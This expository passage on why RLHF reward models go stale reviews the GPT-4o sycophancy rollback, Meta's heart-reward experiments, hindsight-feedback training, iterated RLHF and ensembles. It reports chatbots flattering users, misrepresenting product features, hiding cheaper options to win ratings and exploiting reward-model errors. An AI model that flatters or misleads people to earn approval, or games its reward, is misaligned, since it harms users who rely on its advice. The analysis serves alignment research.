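Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, which depends only on whether they rank pairs of outputs correctly. Suppose a policy writes three explanations equally often, and they deserve scores of 1, 0 and −1. A model that scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01 ranks every pair correctly, but its scores have a variance of only 0.00007. A model that scores them 1, −1 and 0 ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but its scores have a variance of 0.67. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate one trains it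 faster.

In this example, multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would solve the problem, and researchers usually rescale scores for this reason. Ibarz and colleagues, for instance, regularly adjusted theirs to have the same standard deviation over all the stored clips. But scores that are well spread over stored examples can be close together on the current policy's answers. A reward model that separates good answers from terrible ones is useful while the policy writes both, but once the policy stops writing terrible answers, the model may barely distinguish between those that remain. Razin and colleagues prove that different policies can need different reward models for this reason. A frozen reward model can become less useful as the policy improves, even if none of its scores is wrong.

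The proofs assume extremely small training steps and exact calculations. The comparisons between reward models also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every output. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, a policy trained better with a higher-variance proxy than with the true reward.

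High variance alone is not enough, however. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy on random rewards of 0 or 1. These rewards had a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1, but the policy's accuracy on the test problems rose by only 0.65 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

### When the problems or the standards change

A reward model can also go stale while the policy stays the same. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured something close to this when they used their judge on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On the full set of problems, by contrast, its scores had been slightly too low.

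The difficulty of the problems is a likelier cause than the policy exploiting the judge, because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout training. About 36% of the answers used for calibration were right. Suppose an answer has a convincing feature that is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Its chance of being right is 69% if 36% of all answers are right, but 45% if only 17% are. A calibration frozen at the 36% rate would give 69% in both cases.

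Changing the subject had a similar effect. Under the original calibration, answers to which the judge gave a probability above 0.9 were right 87% of the time in maths but only 74% of the time in programming. The judge reads code without running it, so it can miss a bug that a test would find. Refitting the calibration on 100 marked programming answers reduced the typical difference between the judge's probabilities and the actual share of right answers from 0.142 to 0.090.

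A reward model can go stale even when only the appearance of a game changes. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors shown in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, their reward model's predictions became much less accurate.

The standard for a good result stayed fixed in all of these experiments. The correct answer to a maths problem does not depend on people's preferences, and a game's true reward is part of its program. These results therefore cannot show how quickly a reward model goes stale when people's preferences change.

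In the earlier pair of explanations, A scores one point more than B, and the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If this is correct, the model's average loss on new comparisons of A and B is 0.58. If a change in the syllabus then reduces the share who prefer A to 40%, the frozen model still predicts 73%, and its loss rises to 0.91, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%. Training continues to favour A as strongly as before, and the change doesn't show up in the average reward.

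A developer could detect this by asking people to judge some of the original pairs again. Suppose the reward model used to agree with 75% of people's choices but agrees with only 66% of new choices between the same replies. The policy cannot have caused this drop, because the replies have not changed. If the model agrees with only 58% of the same people's choices between the policy's latest replies, the further drop comes from the new replies. Testing only the latest replies would not separate the two causes.

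Adding new comparisons may not correct the reward model quickly if the old ones stay in the training data. Ibarz and colleagues kept every comparison they collected, which makes sense when the aim of the game is fixed. But if 80% of people prefer one kind of reply in the first 5,000 comparisons and only 20% prefer it in the next 1,800, 64% of all the choices still favour it. A reward model fitted to all 6,800 would therefore keep rewarding that kind of reply, even though most people now prefer the alternative.

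## User approval as a stand-in for later benefit

A chatbot company can collect judgements from users as well as from hired raters, for example through a thumbs-up or heart button under a reply. Unlike raters, users live with the results of the advice they get. But they usually react before those results arrive, so their reactions, like raters' choices, depend on what they expect to happen.

### The GPT-4o update

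In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't name that signal in the post.

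A reward can lose influence even if its own scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering reply an extra 0.4 points. With any one change, the honest reply still scores 0.6 points higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. This would fit OpenAI's early assessment that changes which looked beneficial individually may together have shifted the model toward flattery.

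Before the release, the automated test results generally looked good, and users in a small live comparison (an A/B test) seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy and had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. Its A/B tests use thumbs ratings, among other measures. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so the test was a poor check on whether the ratings still reflected good advice.

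The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The two posts establish what OpenAI changed, how its tests came out and what it withdrew, but the explanation of the cause is an inference. OpenAI says only that it "believes" the primary signal lost influence and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The rollback removed every change at once, so it cannot show which one mattered. A better test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and keep everything else the same, but neither post reports such a test.

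It is also unclear how new the signal was. The first post says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while the second describes an additional reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who took this to be the first such reward and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI considers the signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

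Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch and give more weight to hands-on testing. It had also promised in its first post to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. It didn't explain how it would measure this, and people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

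Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Meta has published a controlled comparison in which Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) varied the weight of this reaction while keeping the weights of the other rewards fixed.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Each increase of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These figures are adjusted for differences such as how many prompts the user sent that day. But people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. If so, getting users to give more hearts would do little to keep them, and the surrogate condition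 would fail.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts seen in live tests. They then trained three new versions with different weights on this reward and gave each at least a million prompts from real users.

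| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

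At the highest weight, the chatbot began to end conversations needlessly. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in reply after reply. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. But the goodbyes can explain little of the gain in hearts, because if an extra 2.1% of replies become twice as likely to get one, the total rises by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

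This differs from the gold-model experiments, in which the policy exploited the reward model's errors. Here the reward model's score rose by a third and real hearts rose by 28%, so the score still predicted hearts fairly well. But helpfulness fell by 0.25, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that expert raters would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. A better predictor of hearts would not fix this, because hearts themselves measure something other than helpfulness.

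Han and colleagues report gains in hearts and leave training for retention to future work. Even if the link between hearts and staying were entirely causal, an increase of 0.028 percentage points in hearts would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

### Approval before and after regret

Users sometimes find out what an answer led to before they rate it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where the first two authors work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

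A few conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. Some, for example, immediately wished they hadn't sent a message that Claude drafted. But approval was above average when users had come to believe something false. A later rating therefore helps only if the person recognises what went wrong.

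The data cover only people who chose to leave a rating, and no one knows how they would have rated a different reply. The preference also did not carry over directly to a reward model. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of replies that encouraged this kind of dependence did not change substantially.

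### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows raters the likely consequences of advice before asking for their judgement. In one example from their main test, a customer at an online shop needs a television with 8K resolution at the lowest price. The chatbot knows the features of three televisions, and the customer has to ask about them.

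With immediate feedback, the customer rates the service when the conversation ends. A chatbot that falsely claims a cheap television has 8K may get a high rating, because the customer leaves expecting to be pleased. With hindsight feedback, the customer rates the service after choosing a television and learning whether it has 8K.

The large language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. It compared the service at two shops at a time, and Liang and colleagues trained a smaller chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. To measure the real benefit, they scored a purchase −1 if it lacked the required feature and buying nothing 0. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when a suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

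After PPO training on immediate feedback, one chatbot averaged a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a purchase score of −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the purchase score to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. They had trained both chatbots with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

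| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Those ratings correlated significantly with the purchase score for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback, so immediate ratings may be a reasonable guide when the advice is honest. The participants shopped for features the researchers had assigned, in sessions of about five minutes, so the study cannot show how people would feel after owning a television for a year.

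### When the consequences are simulated

The people in this study learned whether the item met their requirement. In training, a language model simulated the consequences, so the hindsight was itself a learned proxy. Liang and colleagues argue that this proxy is harder to exploit. An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes, which the chatbot can influence. The simulator can forecast the outcome without seeing the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says there can make the forecast more favorable.

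With PPO, the purchase score was 0.18 when a 70-billion-parameter model was the simulator and 0.12 when the simulator was a weaker one, the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. The gap is not much larger than the margins of error, and 0.12 is still far above −0.71.

The chatbot can still influence which item the customer buys. Suppose the simulator predicts satisfaction of 0.9 for a brand whose owners would report 0.5, and correctly predicts 0.7 for another brand. Training would then favour advice that leads customers to the worse brand, even if the chatbot never lies. There is little room for such errors in the shop, because the simulator mainly has to determine whether an item has a required feature. Predicting what a pupil will remember next summer would be much harder.

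The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, leaving out everything later changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, N has to be about 460 before this limit falls below 1. If each step is a day, that is about 15 months. The limit does not cover errors the simulator makes within those 15 months.

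Hindsight can be accurate but incomplete. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model, and learning that its racks were adjustable would not have revealed the cheaper option. Liang and colleagues warn that hindsight limited to the chosen item may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

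The simulated customers are a further approximation. Their preferences matched the majority view of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but the test was small. A simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would match all ten about 6% of the time.

### Outcomes measured weeks later

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal problems with it in 12 sessions.

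After the sessions, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who relied on these immediate reactions would choose the chatbot with the worse later result.

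The difference in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory. The sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, and it affected their emotional well-being no differently than the other chatbots did. The conversations covered topics where uncritical support could be harmful, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, so the study cannot show how sycophantic a chatbot would become if a developer trained it on users' ratings.

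A developer could train on a later event instead. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does this with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. An outcome model predicts from a finished conversation how likely the user is to return. Some of the tests continue 1,500 real conversation openings with a simulated user. A simulated user cannot come back, so the return scores in those tests are only predictions.

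Return visits are also an uncertain sign of benefit, because someone may stop using Ash after recovering or come back every day after becoming dependent on it. Like the hypothetical AI therapist, a chatbot rewarded for return visits could score higher by prolonging treatment indefinitely.

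## Updating the reward model as the policy changes

A developer can keep a reward model from going stale by repeatedly sampling replies from the current policy, asking people to compare them, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. Researchers call this iterated or online RLHF.

If the policy has begun to invent citations, people can rate those replies poorly, and the reward model refitted on their ratings will score such replies lower. As in extinction, the learned signal now changes in response to evidence that the outcome no longer follows it.

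### The first chatbots trained in rounds

Christiano and colleagues (2017) collected comparisons throughout training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied this loop of collecting comparisons and updating the reward model to a chatbot. Their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, which they attributed to a shortage of comparisons between very good replies. To measure this, they split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained policies using only one of the models. Both models gave similar scores early in training, but later the model not used for training gave the policy lower scores than the other did.

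In each round, they trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its replies. They added these comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing to train the previous ones. Training tends to make a policy's replies less varied, which would make the new data less varied too, so they collected replies from several versions of the policy at once.

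A controlled test compared two training runs with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the original models. The other used equal shares from the original models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain did not come from having more data. But the test does not separate the effect of adding data from the earlier policies from the effect of adding best-of-n samples.

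Researchers collecting new comparisons also have to ask the right question. For hostile prompts, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of excellent replies, such as ones that explain why a request is harmful. Many early policies recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped much, and Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best reply instead.

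*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes several months of work on Meta's chatbot, including repeated rounds of reward modelling and RLHF. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) credits both projects with showing that this loop can significantly improve a model, but notes that outsiders cannot fully examine the data and training details. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow.

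### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested the loop under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better reply in each pair, and the researchers fitted a new proxy and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and one with four.

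In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance under every method of combining the comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from its original state each round.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Some of its advantage may come from quantity, since pooling gives the fourth proxy about four times as much data as the first. But using only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than using the first round's, with the same amount of data, so judgements of the policy's recent replies seem to help even without more data. A third method, which sampled equally from all the rounds to keep the total constant, did slightly better than using only the newest.

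Pooling suited this experiment because the gold model's scoring never changed. When people's preferences shift, the pool includes outdated comparisons that slow the correction.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry information forward by combining the proxies themselves, either by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the smaller proxies, none of these methods matched pooling the data. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close by the fourth round.

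How the policy started each round made a large difference. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. If the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its replies had become less varied, which leaves training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. A compromise started each round from

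start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k − 1 + η × policy trained in round k − 1

where the terms are the policies' parameters and η is between 0 and 1. This version improved steadily on average, but it did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised most badly. A better reward model evidently does not undo the damage that an earlier one has done to the policy.

For most methods, gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design the researchers tried. Even when the average proxy and gold scores were close, the distributions of the two scores diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point. The average can therefore hide errors on the highest-scoring replies, which influence training most.

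The results are encouraging for the loop, but the conditions were favourable. The gold model could score any number of replies by the same standard, and the policy was far smaller than current chatbots. Three rounds may not be enough in other settings.

### Whether the loop settles

If developers kept repeating the loop, the reward model might eventually stop changing. Wolf and colleagues borrow the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that stays the same when developers refit it on the outputs of the policy trained against it. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting will reach such a point, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO can break this condition. If two kinds of reply have almost equal scores, a small change in the reward model can reverse which one scores higher, and that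 can change most of what the policy writes.

Refitting the reward model on only the newest replies might bring back old faults. For example, a policy might invent citations until people mark them down, and then start padding its answers. The newest data would no longer include invented citations that people had marked down, so the reward model may start to score them higher again. Keeping the old comparisons makes this less likely.

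A stable reward model can still be wrong. If it underrates explanations with diagrams, the policy stops producing them. People then have no diagrams to judge, so refitting the reward model doesn't correct the mistake. Collecting replies from several versions of the policy, as Bai and colleagues did, makes diagrams more likely to appear among the replies people judge.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

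Because human judgements are expensive, some researchers have tried to update the reward model without new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit it on the original comparisons but give more weight to replies that the current policy is likely to write. For a pair of replies a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

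w = [π(a) π(b)] / [π₀(a) π₀(b)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each reply, the pair counts nine times as much as before.

Giving more weight to old answers that resemble the current policy's can help if the reward model is too simple to match people's judgements everywhere. In the earlier answer-length example, quality rose with length at around 100 words but fell at around 300. A reward model that can only fit a straight line will reward length if most of the answers in its data are short. Once the policy writes 300-word answers, giving more weight to the few old answers of that length would make the line slope downwards. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the unweighted fit can stay wrong for the current policy even with unlimited data, while the weighted fit approaches the best that the reward model can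 do.

The bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest weight, W. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the current policy's replies, so when it is 5 nats, W must be at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound would then exceed the largest possible loss and guarantee nothing. Raising each weight to a power below 1 makes the estimate vary less, but the estimate then reflects the current policy less accurately. With a power of 0.1, a weight of 22,000 becomes about 2.7.

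Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but takes too much computation, so the method refits it after every k updates. Ackermann and colleagues report that the method did significantly better than standard RLHF on summarising and chatbot tasks, though they say it does not necessarily lead to the best policy.

The method needs only old comparisons, but it adds no evidence about the true outcome and cannot reweight something those comparisons don't contain. If none of the original replies included an invented citation, no choice of weights can show what people think of invented citations.

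### Letting the reward model label new replies

Other methods use the policy's new replies but have the reward model judge them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one called R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes text. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of replies. R2M treats the highest-scoring reply as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and updates a small part of the reward model on that pair.

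The results suggest that the hidden states contain useful information. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot test was 28.4% with a frozen reward model, 34.5% with R2M, and 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states. Updating the reward model's scoring layer on its own rankings, without the hidden states, raised the rate to 31.0%. On a summarising task, the same simple update lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%.

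R2M also improved the reward model's accuracy on a standard set of comparisons from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. The policy's hidden states may reflect what it learned about good writing before RLHF, so they can improve accuracy without new judgements. But the comparisons did not come from the policy's latest replies, so this result doesn't measure whether the reward model kept up with the policy.

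Wang and colleagues tested R2M in their own setup and found smaller gains than Huang and colleagues had. With the same 3-billion-parameter policy and training algorithm, the length-adjusted win rate rose by 1.1 points in Wang's test and 3.1 points in Huang's. The two tests compared the policy's answers with those of different reference models, which may explain some of the difference.

Wang and colleagues propose another method, SAVE, because labelling the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as winner and loser can create false distinctions. In one example, the task was to name the topic of a passage, and two correct replies, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.47 and 7.72. Treating them as loser and winner would train the reward model to prefer a particular phrasing.

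SAVE instead compares each reply's score with an estimate of the average score for that prompt, much as a critic does. In the example the estimate was 5.38, so both replies counted as good. Training moves the scores of good replies further above the estimate and the scores of the others further below it. At first, SAVE ignores replies that score within about 1.1 points of the estimate, but this margin shrinks to zero halfway through training.

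After training with SAVE, a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on old preference data gave 76.4%, and labelling the highest and lowest scores gave 76.1%. SAVE reached 76.5% when the policy stayed fixed, so new replies from a changing policy seem to have helped a little. The evaluation used automatic benchmarks and language-model judges, and Wang and colleagues say studies with people would give stronger evidence.

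The SAVE paper argues mathematically that training the policy exposes the reward model's errors and so provides useful data for correcting them. The proof assumes that the loss SAVE minimises grows when those errors grow. But SAVE calculates this loss from the reward model's own scores. If the model confidently overrates a kind of reply, the loss may stay low while the policy produces more of it.

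### A video generator that outran its reward

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a video generator and a reward model that scores videos in a compressed, partly noisy form, before they become visible frames. With a fixed reward model and no other restraint, the score approached its maximum within about 20 updates, but the videos began to blur by the 15th and had collapsed by the 100th.

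A second run added a training term that kept the generator close to real videos. Over 1,000 updates the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a score for the amount of motion fell from 68 to 28. Image quality also declined, but the rate is unclear because the paper reports both 67.1 and 60.0 for a fixed-reward run at update 500.

CORE refits the reward model five to ten times before each generator update. Each refit uses new videos from the generator and an existing pair of real videos, one preferred to the other. The reward model learns to score the preferred real video above both the other real video and the generated one. The generator then trains to match the preferred video's score, with no reward for exceeding it, and to resemble that video in the reward model's internal features.

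CORE assumes that each new video is worse than the preferred real video for the same prompt, without having anyone judge the new one. This assumption is reasonable while the generator is poor, but it would mislead the reward model if the generator made a better video than the real one.

Su and colleagues also tested a co-evolving reward model without the full set of restraints. The generator trained towards a fixed target score, and constantly refitting the reward model to the generator's latest videos did not prevent a collapse in motion. Motion at first improved, reaching 90 at step 300, then fell to 19 by step 750, when the videos were almost static. Their consistency scores rose because a picture that barely moves changes little from frame to frame.

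The full method reached a motion score of 87 at step 600, and its average over six quality measures was 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. But the evidence that it stays stable is limited. According to the paper's appendix, each full-method variant trained the generator for only 100 updates after a shared warm start, whereas the run that collapsed by step 750 had trained its generator for about 550. The appendix also lists two runs with the same training objective that averaged 81.0 and 81.4 on the same six measures, no better than the original generator.

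### Whether co-evolution cures staleness

The methods differ in whether a refit includes anyone's judgement of what the policy now produces.

| Method | What enters each refit | New judgements of current outputs | When it refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Comparisons of the policy's latest replies, often with older ones | Yes | Once a round |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Old comparisons with new weights | No | Every k policy updates |
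| R2M | The policy's hidden states and the reward model's own rankings | No | Every training step |
| SAVE | The reward model's own scores for new replies | No | Every training step |
| CORE | Old pairs of real videos, and new videos assumed to be worse | No | 5–10 times per generator update |

The methods that use no new judgements refit the reward model most often. They can reduce some errors, such as those from fitting the wrong mix of old replies or from random noise in the scores. They can't correct errors that the reward model makes consistently, because its own labels contain the same errors.

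Suppose the reward model scores a reply with invented citations at 2 and an honest reply at 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that people will choose the reply with invented citations 88% of the time. If a person picks the honest reply, retraining on that label narrows the gap between the scores. The loss gradient with respect to the gap has a size of 0.88, the difference between the prediction and the choice. If the reward model labels the pair instead, it picks the reply it scored higher, the one with invented citations, and retraining widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.12.

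SAVE's estimate of the average would not prevent this. If a fifth of the replies to a prompt contain invented citations, the average score is 0.4, so those replies count as good and the honest ones as bad. The policy then learns to invent more citations, the reward model's confidence in them increases, and training can stabilize with both models making the same error.

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue loses value because the missing food makes R zero. If an animal used its own expectation in place of R, the rule would become

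V ← V + α(V − V) = V

and the cue would never extinguish, however many times the animal saw it.

A small amount of human feedback may not break the agreement. Suppose people label one in ten of these pairs and always choose the honest reply, while the reward model labels the rest. Nine labels in ten then favour invented citations, and the gap settles at ln 9, or about 2.2, slightly worse than at the start. If all labels count equally, people would have to supply more than half of them to reverse the ranking. A developer could give human labels more weight, but none of these studies tested how much weight they would need.

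Refitting therefore corrects an outdated reward model only to the extent that it adds outside evidence. When a computer can mark maths answers, as in the earlier examples of refitted step scores, each batch provides such evidence with little effort. Human comparisons also provide it, but only about what people can see in a reply, so a company could refit its reward model every day on new thumbs-up ratings and still train its chatbot to flatter.

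### How often people need to judge again

Researchers know little about how often a developer needs new judgements. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) ran two rounds of the loop with agents that people asked to build towers, starting from 55,000 recorded episodes. It concluded that more research was needed on how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback. Wolf and colleagues used the same number of training steps in every round, so their plateau after three rounds doesn't show whether shorter or longer rounds would have worked better.

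The distance the policy has moved is an unreliable guide by itself, as the early failure of the legal model in *Better Call Reward* showed. Developers can check more directly by having people compare a few of the policy's latest replies and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. But agreement can fall even when the reward model is up to date. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues, fitted to data from every stage, agreed with people on 74% of test comparisons from the original models and only 67% of those from the latest policies, probably because good replies are harder to tell apart. If agreement falls, a developer could refit the reward model on some of the new comparisons and test it on the rest. If agreement recovers, the old reward model was out of date. If it stays low, the replies may be too close in quality for more such comparisons to help much.

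A delayed outcome also limits how often the best evidence can arrive. Every week, the school could ask teachers to compare the software's latest lesson plans, then refit its scores. But it would learn only once a year whether the teachers' choices still matched what pupils remembered, and the software might have changed fifty times by then.

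## Limiting how hard the reward model is pushed

A developer who cannot correct a reward model's errors can still limit how much the policy exploits them by giving doubtful replies lower scores or stopping training before the errors outweigh the improvement.

### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. If the models have learned different errors, disagreement between them is a sign that at least one is wrong. The developer can use the mean of their scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

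score = mean − λ × variance

λ sets how much disagreement counts. Using either of the last two cautious scores is called pessimism. Suppose an honest reply deserves a score of 1, a reply with invented citations deserves −1, and λ is 0.5.

| Reply | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented citations, one model badly wrong | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
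| Invented citations, all models wrong | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When one of the three models is badly wrong, the invented citations still get the higher mean score, but the honest reply scores higher under the two cautious rules. When all three models make the same error, their scores agree, so the invented citations score higher under every rule.

Taking the minimum score can also hurt good replies. If a reply deserves 3 and the models score it 3, 3 and 0, its minimum of 0 ranks it below the honest reply.

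The models' scores also need a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not set. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum will nearly always come from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

### Early results with ensembles

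In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles of five proxies. They trained the proxies in each ensemble on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed. In some runs, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than those of single proxies, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Gold scores never declined when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty, but they did when it used the mean and the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a KL penalty to prevent a decline, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered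 its final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, to compare ensembles with shared pretraining to ensembles with separate pretraining. In a best-of-n test on summaries, an ensemble with separate pretraining beat the starting policy 90% of the time, versus 87.3% for one with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the tested models' errors.

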